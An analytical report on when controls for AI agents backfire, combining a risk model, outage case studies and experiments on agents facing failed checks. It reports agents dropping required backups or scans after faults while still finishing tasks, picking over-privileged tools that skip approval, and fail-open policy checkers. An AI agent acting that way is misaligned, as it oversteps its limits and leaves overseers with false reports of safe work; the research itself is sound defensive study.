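In Sagan's third mechanism, *overcompensation*, people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. He cites research showing that child poisonings rose after laws required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986. Joints in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, wanted to wait because of the cold, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. The cold stiffened both seals, and both failed. The official inquiry instead emphasised pressure to launch, while the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's procedures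 had made a known risk seem normal.

The whole purpose of a control is often to give AI agents more freedom. For example, a company installs a monitor so that agents can work without a person approving each step. Relying on the monitor is reasonable while it works, but the company may keep relying on it after it stops working.

Norman adds to Sagan's list the "dedicated worker" problem, in which the most committed staff will work around a safety rule that gets in the way, for example by propping open a locked door. An operator who switches off a broken webhook to restore service does much the same. Managers may then keep assigning work to agents as though the check were still in place.

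### When control backfires

A simple model shows how these effects combine. It is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a company's agents pay 1,000 invoices a month with no control at all, and errors and fraud cost an average of $10 a payment. The company loses $120,000 a year. It then installs a control. The harm that follows, relative to having no control, is:

k(1 − a × d) + x

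Here k is the growth in risky actions the company allows because it has the control. The control works a share a of the time, and while working it stops a share d of harmful actions. The last term, x, is the harm the control itself does, as a fraction of the original $120,000. A result above 1 means the company would have suffered less harm without the control.

| Situation | k | a | d | x | Relative harm | Loss a year |
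|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra payments | 1 | 99% | 95% | 0 | 0.06 | $7,000 |
| Ten times as many payments | 10 | 99% | 95% | 0 | 0.6 | $71,000 |
| The same, but the control is silently down for a month | 10 | 92% | 95% | 0 | 1.3 | $155,000 |
| Ten times as many payments, and the control does harm of its own | 10 | 99% | 95% | 0.5 | 1.1 | $131,000 |
| Twenty times as many payments, with a control that is never down | 20 | 100% | 95% | 0 | 1.0 | $120,000 |

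In the third case, the agents make 10,000 unchecked payments during the silent month, which cost the company $100,000, and the other eleven months cost it $55,000. If the company had noticed the failure at once and stopped paying, it would have lost only the $55,000, plus any cost of paying late. At this level of activity, if the control is silently down for more than about 19 days a year, the company would have been better off with its original, smaller operation.

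The formula also shows that a silent failure does no extra harm by itself. If the company gives its agents no additional freedom, k stays at 1, and a control that fails silently leaves the company no worse off than having no control. Such a failure adds harm only if people rely on the control, by letting agents do more or by dropping their own checks. A control that crashes the system or acts wrongly can do harm without any such reliance, and x includes that harm.

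Control therefore backfires when:

k > (1 − x) / (1 − a × d)

If x is zero and the control works 99% of the time, it does more harm than no control once risky actions grow more than about 17-fold. If it fails silently for a month each year, the threshold falls to about eight-fold. The argument applies only above the threshold, so it is not a general rule against adding controls. The formula does not measure how often real organisations cross the threshold. That depends on what the failures of their control layers have done.

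The model assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly over the year, but an attacker who learns that the control is down will act then. It also assumes that the new payments are no riskier than the old ones. If the company's new confidence leads it to let agents pay unfamiliar suppliers, k has to weight each payment by the harm it could do.

### Harm per action and the value of the work

Even in the year with a silent month, the average loss per payment falls from $10 to $1.29. The total loss rises only because the agents make ten times as many payments. Whether the control counts as a success therefore depends on whether harm is measured per action or in total.

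The extra payments are also useful. The company makes 108,000 more payments a year and loses $35,000 more, about 32 cents per additional payment. If having an agent pay an invoice saves more than 32 cents of a clerk's time, the company gains overall. Overcompensation can therefore be sensible, as when people drive faster on a better road and accept some of the added risk.

This defence works best when the same people get the benefits and bear the losses, so it is weaker if the savings go to the company while the harm falls on customers whose money or data the agents handle. It fails for harm that no amount of saved time could make up for.

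It is also hard to decide what would have happened without the control. Under the model's assumptions, the company would have kept its agents to 1,000 payments a month. If competition would have pushed it to 10,000 anyway, the right baseline is an unchecked loss of $1.2 million a year, and even a control that fails silently for one month prevents 87% of that. Critics of added controls therefore have to show that a control caused the growth in risk, not just that the two arrived together.

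### Organisations that run complex systems safely

Other researchers disagree with Perrow's pessimism. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied what they called *high-reliability organisations*, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which had run hazardous and complicated systems safely for long periods. In a passage that Institutional Investor quotes, Sagan acknowledges that many in this field consider redundancy necessary for such a record. According to *High reliability organizations* (2019), the systems engineer Nancy Leveson examines the same kinds of accident as Perrow but is more confident that people can prevent them.

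These cases show that extra controls don't always backfire. They are less useful for estimating how often controls succeed, because the researchers chose organisations for their good records. Air traffic controllers also work with live traffic every day, whereas a person who supervises an AI monitor may see hardly any failures and so get little of the practice that Bainbridge considers essential.

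Perrow agrees that air traffic control became safer, but he credits better organisation and technology with making it less complex and less tightly coupled. The disagreement is partly about whether skilled people can safely run a complex, tightly coupled system or must simplify it first. A long safe record can't settle this, because Perrow says that a "normal" accident may be rare.

More practically, Bunn suggests using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites stage to measure how guard forces of different sizes perform. He wants people outside the guard force to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to look hard for their own shirking. But the guards know when an exercise is under way, so they are probably more alert than usual. A company can test its control layer with less warning by quietly switching off a monitor in a sandbox and timing how long its staff take to notice.

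## What failures of control layers have done

The case for fewer controls depends on whether controls cause more harm when they fail than when they are missing. Detailed public reports on failed control layers for AI agents are still rare, so most of the evidence comes from cloud services, security software, a power grid and an airliner, where operators or official inquiries have explained what went wrong. In these cases, a control took down the system it governed, failed silently or acted wrongly.

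### Checks that took down what they governed

On 12 June 2025, Google's cloud services began refusing customers' requests because Service Control, the main program that checks those requests, had crashed. Google accepts a request only after confirming that the customer has permission and is within its quota. Service Control does roughly the job of the policy engine in the invoice example. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's report on the failure on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

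Google introduced the fault on 29 May, when it added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code one region at a time. The new code ran only for policies that required it, and none existed yet, so the gradual release never tested it. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an update added a policy with blank fields. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

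Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The new code had a "red button" for switching it off, and they had pressed it in every region within 40 minutes of the start of the outage. Most regions recovered within two hours. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in Iowa, where the restarting copies of Service Control all read the policy database at once and overloaded it, much as lease renewals overloaded an AWS system four months later.

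Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists more than 70 affected cloud products, including Google's own permission service, as well as Gmail and nine other workplace products. GitLab, which hosts software projects, had almost three hours of complete outages or severe degradation, according to its *Incident Review* (2025). Ventrata's customers had trouble completing orders and payments. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its status page had gone down too. Some customers' monitoring also ran on the same cloud. Virtual servers already running carried on, as static stability would predict.

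Google said it would split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests would still go through when a check breaks. It also promised to roll out policy data gradually and to release new features turned off. Failing open suits a quota check, where the worst result is that some customers use more than their share for a few hours, but it suits a permission check much less, because a stranger might then read a customer's files. Google did not say whether its permission checks would fail open.

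The engineers restored service by bypassing the new check, which is also the quickest fix for a broken Kubernetes webhook. But Google had prepared the switch for this bypass in advance, and it turned off only one part of the checking.

A safety filter that all of Google's Gemini models depend on caused a smaller outage in February 2026. According to Google Cloud (2026), a configuration change made the filter mishandle certain requests and lose capacity. For 1 hour and 58 minutes, customers in the United States and on the global service got more errors than usual from every Gemini model on Google's Vertex AI platform. Products built on the models, including a customer-support agent, also had trouble. Engineers reversed the change and added capacity. Google did not mention any fault in the models themselves.

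The first public notice, on Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026), mentioned only a recent configuration change. Google named the safety filter five days later, so a count of control failures based on first notices would have missed this one.

CrowdStrike, a security company, caused a much larger failure on 19 July 2024. Its Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, where it can see what every program does and block the malicious ones. Son put his gateway for agents' tool calls in the kernel for a similar reason, so that agents couldn't get around it. But a crash in the kernel takes the whole machine down.

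CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing value. In February 2024, the company introduced a type of detection rule with 21 fields, each of which Falcon would compare with a value describing activity on the computer. The code that supplied the values provided only 20. This did no harm at first, because every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule whose 21st field was not a wildcard. Falcon tried to read the 21st value, went past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

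CrowdStrike's program for checking new rules before release was also written as if Falcon would receive 21 values, so it approved the rule. The automated tests had missed the mismatch because they used wildcards in the last field.

More than 8 million Windows systems crashed and restarted repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair by hand the machines that had already crashed. It took ten days to get about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines back online. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that computers running Linux or macOS weren't affected because they don't use the file that contained the rule.

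CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made Falcon check the length of the list before reading it. It also began testing every field without wildcards, releasing new rules in stages and letting customers choose when to receive them.

Changes to data or settings that the control reads triggered all three failures, as well as Cloudflare's outage of November 2025. Google and Cloudflare had released new code in stages but sent data everywhere at once. In an agent control layer, the equivalent change might be a new payment limit or a newly approved supplier. A finance manager could make such changes several times a week without an engineer's review.

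### Monitoring that locked engineers out

A new telemetry service caused a four-hour outage at OpenAI on 11 December 2024, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters, and engineers had added the telemetry service to collect measurements of the clusters' control planes. It made every machine in a cluster send requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to process as the cluster grew. In clusters with thousands of machines, these requests overwhelmed the control plane.

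Programs on a Kubernetes cluster can mostly do without the control plane for a while, so ChatGPT could have kept running. But OpenAI's programs looked up each other's addresses through a service that depended on the control plane. Each machine kept a copy of recent addresses. As those copies expired over the next 20 minutes, the programs lost contact with one another.

The stored addresses gave OpenAI some extra time, but they also kept programs looking healthy while the change spread, so it reached every cluster. The telemetry service had caused no trouble in testing because the test cluster was too small to show the problem.

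Leases on agents' permissions could hide a fault in the same way. Agents with 15-minute leases, for example, would keep working for at least ten minutes after a release broke the control layer. An engineer who releases a bad change to one group of agents and waits five minutes would see them all working, and might release it to the next group. The engineer should wait longer than a lease lasts, or watch whether renewals succeed.

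OpenAI's alerts went off three minutes before customers noticed a problem, and engineers knew the cause by 3:16 p.m. They needed to remove the telemetry service, but could do so only through the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They made the clusters smaller, blocked some of the traffic to the control planes and gave the control planes more servers. These steps eventually restored their access, and the last cluster recovered at 7:38 p.m., more than four hours after they had found the cause.

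OpenAI promised an emergency route into the control plane that would work under any load. It also planned to release infrastructure changes in stages, make its services less dependent on the control plane and test how long they could run without it.

Render, another cloud company, had a similar incident in which telemetry overloaded its control plane. Render says that isolating its address service from the control plane contained the damage. This is Render's own explanation, but two similar faults with such different results are good evidence for separating the control plane from the work it manages.

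### Failures that nobody noticed

Google and OpenAI knew within minutes that something had broken, but control-room operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, didn't notice when their alarm system stopped working on 14 August 2003. By that evening, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. A joint task force of the two governments reconstructed the events in its final report of April 2004.

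The alarm software was supposed to alert operators when a power line failed or carried too much current. At 2:14 p.m. it stalled while processing an event, and no more alarms appeared. A stalled alarm system looks the same as one that has detected no problems. At 2:41 the server running the software failed and a backup took over, but the program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. An automatic message alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server but didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

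Between 3:05 and 3:42, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut off, and the operators got no alarm for any of them. People at other companies telephoned to report problems, but the operators trusted their own system, which showed nothing wrong. They realised it had failed only at about 3:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms had stopped. At 4:06 the loss of another line set off a chain of failures across the region that lasted about seven minutes.

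The task force concluded that operators might have prevented the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06. That would have been drastic, and the operators had little reason to consider it while their screens looked normal. The task force cited estimates that the blackout cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

The alarm failure was only one cause. FirstEnergy hadn't trimmed its trees properly and didn't understand how vulnerable its part of the grid was. The regional organisation that should have noticed the danger had problems with its own monitoring software for most of the afternoon. The alarm failure did harm because the operators relied on alarms to know when to act. If they had known the alarms had failed, they could have checked the lines in other ways and taken the telephone calls more seriously. The task force's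 main recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory, which Congress did in 2005.

People can also rely on a control that was never there. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security evaluations. The testers had let the models attempt attacks, which would have been reckless on an open network, because they believed the evaluations were isolated from the outside world. The evaluations were misconfigured and had no such isolation.

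### A control that acted on one bad reading

MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing added MCAS because the plane's larger engines changed how the plane handled in steep climbs and turns. If the wings met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

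That sensor gave readings about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, according to Indonesia's accident investigators. MCAS pushed the nose down unnecessarily. The pilots brought it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after another false reading triggered MCAS.

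In its final report on the aircraft in September 2020, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure criticised Boeing for relying on a single sensor and for assuming that pilots would quickly counter any malfunction. Most pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. The original version could move the tail at most 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final one could move it 2.5 degrees, repeatedly.

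The revised MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This makes MCAS fail open, since the aircraft flies without it when they disagree. The revised system also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overpower it.

This was a reasonable choice because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2020 that the 737 MAX was stable in its tests with or without MCAS. MCAS is therefore the clearest of these examples of a control that probably did more harm than its absence would have.

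The closest equivalent in an agent control layer is a monitor that can freeze accounts or reverse payments by itself. If it acts on a single fraud detector's score, a fault in that detector could cause it to freeze every supplier's account. If it can act again after a person overrules it, that person may have to undo the same mistake over and over, as the Lion Air pilots did. The company could require a second, independent signal before the monitor acts, and stop it from repeating an action that somebody has reversed.

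### Incidents where control was weak or absent

Most public reports about AI agents describe an agent that did something harmful with too little in place to stop it. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) collects 62 such incidents: 35 from the AI Incident Database, 26 from companies' reports and researchers' disclosures, and one from a repository at MIT. All involved systems that planned their own steps and used tools, and the collection excludes robots and failures that occurred only in benchmarks. Thirty-seven of the incidents happened in 2025.

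The framework divides the control of agents into four layers and assigns each incident to the earliest layer that would have interrupted it had that layer worked properly. Suppose a thief hides an instruction in an invoice and the payment agent sends him $18,000. If tighter permissions would have prevented the payment, the incident belongs to the first layer, which governs the individual agent. If a manager should also have caught the payment and nobody could reverse it, supervision and operations count as secondary layers. The table gives both the primary and secondary counts.

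| Layer | Examples of controls | Incidents assigned to it | Incidents in which it played any part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agent | Guardrails, limits on tools | 52 | 53 |
| Groups of agents | Monitoring of interactions, rules for shared memory | 7 | 17 |
| Human supervision | Approvals, escalation, overrides | 2 | 43 |
| Operations | Staged releases, logs, rollback | 1 | 49 |

Common failures in the first layer included agents following hidden instructions to leak data or transfer money. In 51 of the 62 incidents, at least one other layer also failed to help. This seems to support adding controls, since in most of the incidents a working control could have made a difference at more than one point.

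However, the coding rule makes that result almost inevitable. It classifies each incident by the control that would have helped, so every incident counts as a shortage of working control. An incident would get the same code whether the company had no payment limit, its limit had crashed or its agent had found a way around the limit. The scheme also has no category for harm that a control caused. One mechanism the paper lists, a backlog of requests for remote confirmation, sounds like a check that couldn't keep up. But the published counts don't show how many of the 62 incidents involved a broken control and how many a missing one.

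Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that their rule pushes incidents towards the first layer. They also warn that public data "over-represents spectacular failures and under-represents silent ones", so they probably undercount failures of supervision and operations. They present their results as evidence about how failures combine, not as precise measurements.

The selection of incidents is uncertain too. Language models classified the incidents, and the first author settled disagreements. Two runs of one model, with differently worded instructions, agreed well, with a kappa of 0.83 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). A model from another company agreed less well with the first model, at 0.64, mostly because the two differed over which systems counted as agents. Settling those disagreements added about a dozen incidents, roughly a fifth of the final collection.

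Recorded control failures may also be rare because few companies have controls that could fail. Telukunta and colleagues scored the controls in 35 publicly described deployments from 0 to 1 at each layer. The averages were 0.25 for individual agents, 0.23 for supervision, 0.24 for operations and 0 for groups of agents. They counted a control as absent if no public document described it, so the true figures may be higher.

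The share of incidents with missing controls is informative only if we know how many agents were running without those controls. Suppose 90 companies run agents without a monitor, ten run them with one, and every company has one incident a year. Then 90% of incidents happen without a monitor, even though the monitors make no difference.

### Failed and missing controls in hospitals

Hospitals allow a more direct comparison, because both failed and missing security controls have shut down their computers. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet services to detect cyberattacks when the faulty CrowdStrike rule went out, so they could see which services stopped responding. They reported the results in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025).

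Of the 2,232 American hospitals with data, 759 had disruptions immediately after the update. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including portals for viewing records and medical images, and systems for monitoring babies before birth. In one of the two sets of scans, the median organisation was down for 5.1 hours. A few services took more than two days to recover.

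The researchers measured services from the outside, so they couldn't tell whether any patient came to harm or whether CrowdStrike caused each disruption. But the same scans found 128 disruptions on the day of the outage, compared with an average of six a day in the preceding two weeks, so most of the 128 were probably connected with the outage.

Successful attacks cause much longer disruptions. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike outage, a hospital that switches to backup procedures after an attack uses them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of $10 million. WannaCry, the 2017 global malware attack, disrupted 50 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* puts the damage at almost 20,000 cancelled appointments and £92 million, and attributes it to Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer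 supported. The UK's National Audit Office found instead that most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but nobody had installed the available update. In both accounts, the missing control was an up-to-date operating system.

| Event | What went wrong with the control | Hospitals affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | It crashed the computers it protected | 759 of the 2,232 studied | About 5 hours (median) |
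| WannaCry, 2017 | It was missing | 50 | About 4 days |
| Average successful attack | It was missing or the attacker got past it | Usually one organisation | More than 24 days |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many attacks the security software had to prevent to make up for its failure. If all 759 hospitals were down for 5.1 hours, they lost about 160 days in total, about as much as in seven successful attacks on single hospitals. The average outage was probably longer than the median because some services took days to recover. If the average was 20 hours, the hospitals lost about 630 days, or as much as in 26 attacks.

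Counting only downtime, then, the software was worth having if it had prevented between seven and 26 successful attacks on these hospitals in all the years they had used it. One attack for every 30 to 110 hospitals seems a modest requirement for security software, but nobody has published how many it prevented. A day of downtime can also do more harm when a third of hospitals have trouble at once, because ambulances may not be able to go to the next hospital as they can when only one is under attack. And the alternative to CrowdStrike was usually another company's security software, not an unprotected computer.

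### What the cases can and can't show

Google's outage proves that a malformed policy can stop a worldwide service, and the 2003 blackout proves that operators can rely on a dead alarm for more than an hour. Engineers designing a control layer should prepare for both. But the number of such reports doesn't show how often controls fail, because companies and governments investigate the worst failures most thoroughly. If a policy engine crashes for ten minutes when traffic is low, the company that runs it probably won't publish a report.

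This selection also distorts comparisons between kinds of failure. In these cases, the controls that crashed mostly wasted people's time, while the silent failure and the wrong action contributed to a regional blackout and 346 deaths. Silent failures may well be worse, since they last longer, but these cases are weak evidence of that. People usually discover a silent failure only when it leads to harm, whereas they notice a crash whether or not it does any lasting damage. An inquiry would not include, for example, an alarm system that stalled unnoticed and recovered before anything went wrong.

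The harm that controls prevent is even harder to see. Service Control refuses unauthorised requests every day, and nobody writes incident reports about those refusals. Anthropic's count of blocked decisions, about 21,000 in a billion, is an unusual record of what controls stop, although not every block prevented damage.

The outages at Google, CrowdStrike and OpenAI are examples of x in the formula for when control backfires, the harm a control does by itself. The stalled alarm at FirstEnergy reduced a, the share of time a control works. Neither the reports on these failures nor the incidents in the CASE collection give d, the share of harmful actions a working control stops, or k, the growth in risky actions that people allow because they have the control. The public record therefore can't show whether controls in general do more harm than good.

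Operators' responses are some evidence for keeping controls. Google, CrowdStrike and Boeing all kept the control that had failed and changed how it fails, and they knew more than outsiders about what it normally prevented. But their judgement isn't independent, because CrowdStrike sells its control and Boeing would have had to go back to regulators with a different aircraft if it had removed MCAS. The owners of the Fermi 1 reactor had less reason to keep their flow guides, and they removed them.

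### What data would settle the question

Incident reports would be more useful if they stated whether each relevant control was missing, switched off, bypassed, broken, working or itself the cause of the harm. Researchers could then count failed and missing controls separately, which the CASE coding doesn't allow. The reports would need updating after the investigation, since the first notice often leaves out the cause, as it did with Google's safety filter.

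Researchers would also need to know how many agents ran with and without each control, and for how long. Small samples would limit what they could conclude. When n trials produce no failures, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n, which is called the *rule of three*. A company that runs a control layer for one year without a serious failure can therefore say only that it probably has fewer than three a year. If a hundred similar companies pooled a year of records without any failures, they could put the limit at about one failure per company every 33 years. The pooled records would provide less information if the companies shared a supplier, because one fault could affect them all.

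To estimate how much harm a control prevents, a company could run a random sample of blocked actions in a sealed copy of its systems. It would first have to confirm that the copy was sealed, given what happened in Anthropic's evaluations. If 20 of 1,000 sampled actions did damage in the copy, about 2% of all blocks prevented damage. At Anthropic's rate of blocking, that would be roughly 430 harmful actions blocked per billion decisions. The company would also have to record how bad each one was, because one stolen database may matter more than hundreds of deleted drafts.

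The freedom that people give agents because of a control is harder to measure, but a company could introduce a new monitor to its teams in random order. Comparing teams with and without the monitor over the first few months would show whether, and by how much, it led teams to let agents make larger payments or work without approval. It would also show whether total losses rose or fell. A company could do this only for actions whose harm it was willing to accept in the teams still waiting, so the method suits drafts and searches better than payments.

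To detect silent failures, companies could submit dummy payments and similar test actions at random times, not just when they release new rules, and count how many get through. This would find failures that never led to an incident, so companies could estimate *a* without waiting for one.

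## What agents do when a check fails

During an hour-long outage, Anthropic's research agents with 15-minute leases would make about six decisions that the monitor would have blocked. This estimate assumes that agents behave the same way when a check is down as when it is working. Outage reports can't show whether that is true, because most of them concern programs that don't look for another way to finish a job. Researchers have therefore broken checks on purpose and recorded what agents did next.

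### Agents that drop a protection

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents routine jobs that each required a protection. Before changing a file, an agent had to back it up. Before uploading a file, the agent had to have it scanned for sensitive information and confirm that it was authorised to send the file. Before querying a database, the agent had to have its access validated. The researchers then made the backup, scanning or validation service fail. The agent received an error or an unclear result and could try again, look for another tool, stop, or carry on without the protection.

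Seven models attempted 12 task templates, four for each kind of job. Each model attempted each template three times with all services working, three times with random faults and three times with faults aimed at the protection service, for a total of 756 runs. The researchers judged the 747 runs that ended normally by checking the files, uploads and queries rather than relying on the agents' reports.

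| Condition | Runs | Protection lost for any reason | Protection dropped after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 runs (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 49.4% | 41 runs (16.5%) |

Agents went without a required protection in a third of the runs where nothing had failed. Even with targeted faults, only 41 of the roughly 123 losses followed a fault. A more reliable service would not have prevented the rest, which had other causes, such as an agent never using the service.

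In 39 of the 50 runs where an agent dropped a protection after a fault, the agent still finished the task. A manager who looked only at the results would have seen a completed upload and no sign that the scan was missing.

The effect of targeted faults varied widely by model. Compared with runs without faults, they raised the loss rate by 58 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 28 for GPT-4o mini and 22 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other four models showed no clear increase, but not always because they kept the protection. DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36 of its targeted runs, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped it from the start in 25 of 36, so the faults could not make it drop the protection in those runs.

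Across all seven models, the loss rate with targeted faults was about one and a half times the rate without faults. If Anthropic's agents reacted the same way, which nobody has tested, the six decisions would become about nine. The variation between models matters more than the average, because a company usually runs one or two models and doesn't know in advance whether they behave like DeepSeek Flash or Qwen Plus.

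### Telling the agent that the check failed

Ma and colleagues tested whether agents carry on because they misread the error. In another 1,296 runs with four models, they varied what the failing service reported, and clearer wording made little difference. Agents dropped the protection in 30% of runs when the service reported that the check had failed, 31% when it reported that the check was incomplete and 34% when it reported that the result was unknown.

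Adding cryptographically signed evidence to an "unknown" result helped some models. DeepSeek Flash went from dropping protections six times in 36 runs to not dropping any, but GPT-4o mini didn't improve. In 68 runs, agents went ahead with unprotected actions after a verification tool had given them a genuine negative result. Each time an agent dropped a protection, it had already received the failure notice and written a new response, so the action wasn't already under way when the service failed.

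DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the protection more often when the service could fail repeatedly. It did so in 7 of 36 runs when the service could fail once, 16 when it could fail twice and 20 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such pattern (13, 10 and 11), and when the service could fail three times, all 11 drops came after just one failure. A gateway that retried a failed check before reporting it would therefore protect an agent like DeepSeek V4 Pro from many short faults. It would help Qwen Plus only if the retry succeeded before any error reached the agent.

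### Enforcement outside the agent

Ma and colleagues then put a gate between the agent and the files, uploads and databases. The gate checks for valid evidence that a scan covers the file's current contents and its destination, rather than checking whether the agent called the scanner. An agent that edits a file after scanning it therefore has to scan it again. For a change to a file, the gate checks for an identical copy of the original, made with any tool.

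Four models attempted the 12 templates with and without faults under three arrangements, for a total of 864 runs. The first arrangement had no enforcement. In the second, the gate blocked unprotected actions with a general refusal. In the third, the refusal also specified which condition was missing and how to meet it. Agents had the same alternative tools in all three. In the runs with faults, the first three calls to the protection service failed.

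All 97 losses of protection occurred in runs without enforcement. The 576 runs with a gate had none, as expected of a correctly built gate. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove a gate in real use would cover every route to a sensitive action.

The more useful result is that the agents still finished much of their work. Without enforcement, DeepSeek V4 Pro finished all 36 of its tasks during faults, but only 19 of them safely. With blocking alone, it finished nearly all of them safely. The model was already able to find a safe route, and it took one when the gate blocked the shorter route.

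Weaker models needed the extra help. GPT-4o mini finished 26% of its tasks with blocking alone and 64% with help, although the uncertainty range for that gain just reaches zero. DeepSeek Flash went from 78% to 100%, a firmer result. Qwen Plus improved less. The gate could also check an agent's whole recovery plan in advance, but it accepted only 23 plans, so most of the benefit probably came from the advice.

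*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested a fail-closed gate with five Qwen models doing customer-service tasks. Without the gate, agents carried out at least 33 calls that the written policy forbade, and none with it. They succeeded at 72.7% of tasks without the gate, 68.9% when it only refused calls, and 70.9% when it also gave the reason.

These experiments have three limits. Five of the seven models that Ma and colleagues tested belong to series first released in 2024 or 2025, and three are small, cheap versions. In the runs with language models, the services behind the gate failed, but the gate never did. The experiments also included no agents that had never had a protection service, so they can't show whether a failing control is worse than none. An agent that uploads a file after the scanner fails may be doing what it would have done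 without a scanner, or it may be taking more risk because its instructions led it to expect one.

### Newer models and broader permissions

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested eleven models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered six tools that could all do the job, three with narrow permissions and three with broader permissions than the job needed. The researchers made the narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection, and counted how often an agent used a broad tool while a narrow one was still available.

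Six of the eleven models used a broad tool in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in about 10% and Claude 4.6 Sonnet in about 3%. GPT-5.2 usually used a broad tool after narrow ones had failed. It started with a broad tool in 5 scenarios, switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35.

In 116 of the scenarios, the broad tools skipped a validation or approval step. GPT-5.2 used such a tool in 5% of these scenarios and Claude 4.6 Sonnet in 1%, compared with 74% for the older LLaMA-3.1-8B. The newer models did much better, but at a million decisions an hour, a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 skipped steps an hour. The test is only indirect evidence of what agents do in a control outage, because the tools that failed were ordinary tools, not checks.

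Yang and colleagues told agents to prefer narrow permissions and to retry before using broader ones, but the instruction had less effect after failed attempts. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with its level of privilege. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the move to a broad tool until the agent had tried the narrow ones. Combining labels with an instruction worked better, but in the most successful case agents finished only 51% of scenarios without using a broad tool.

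### Errors converted into approvals

If agents can't be relied on to keep a protection in place, the code around them has to enforce it and handle its own errors. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. In some of these calls the model chooses the next tool, and in others it judges whether an action may run.

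Missing checks are hard to find by reading code, because a reader tends to accept whatever the code leaves out. Weng and colleagues therefore divided the search among four AI agents that saw different things. The first described what each call was for without mentioning how the program checked it. The second saw only that description and listed the conditions the program ought to enforce, called the *expected contract*. The third saw only the code and listed the conditions it did enforce, and the fourth compared the lists. Human reviewers checked the work at every step.

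Programs ran checks both before and after the call at 82% of the places where they called a model. Only 5.3% of the places that could be judged (26 of 492) met every condition in their expected contract. Overall, the programs met 37% of the individual conditions. A typical program confirmed that the model's reply had the right format, but not that the tool named in the reply was one the program had offered.

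In 130 cases, the code allowed what a condition forbade. In 57 of these (44%), the program failed open, meaning that after an error it either substituted a default or passed the failure on as a normal result.

An optional policy checker in one coding agent asks a language model whether a proposed tool call complies with the security policy. The model can allow the call, refuse it or refer it to the user. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the checker returns "allow". The checker's code can finish in six ways, and five of them let the call through.

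The same program has two later safeguards that fail closed, meaning they refuse an action if a checker reports an error. That setting was correct, but it had no effect on these errors because the policy checker had already turned each one into an ordinary approval. The later safeguards couldn't tell an outage from a model that had read the request and approved it.

Treating a failed check as a refusal is safer than treating it as an approval. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops coding agents from leaking data, refuses when a check times out, returns an unreadable reply or fails to go through. But if a checker reports an error as an ordinary refusal, operators may not realise that it has broken. A separate "could not decide" result would be better, because later safeguards could still refuse the action and a monitor could count the failures.

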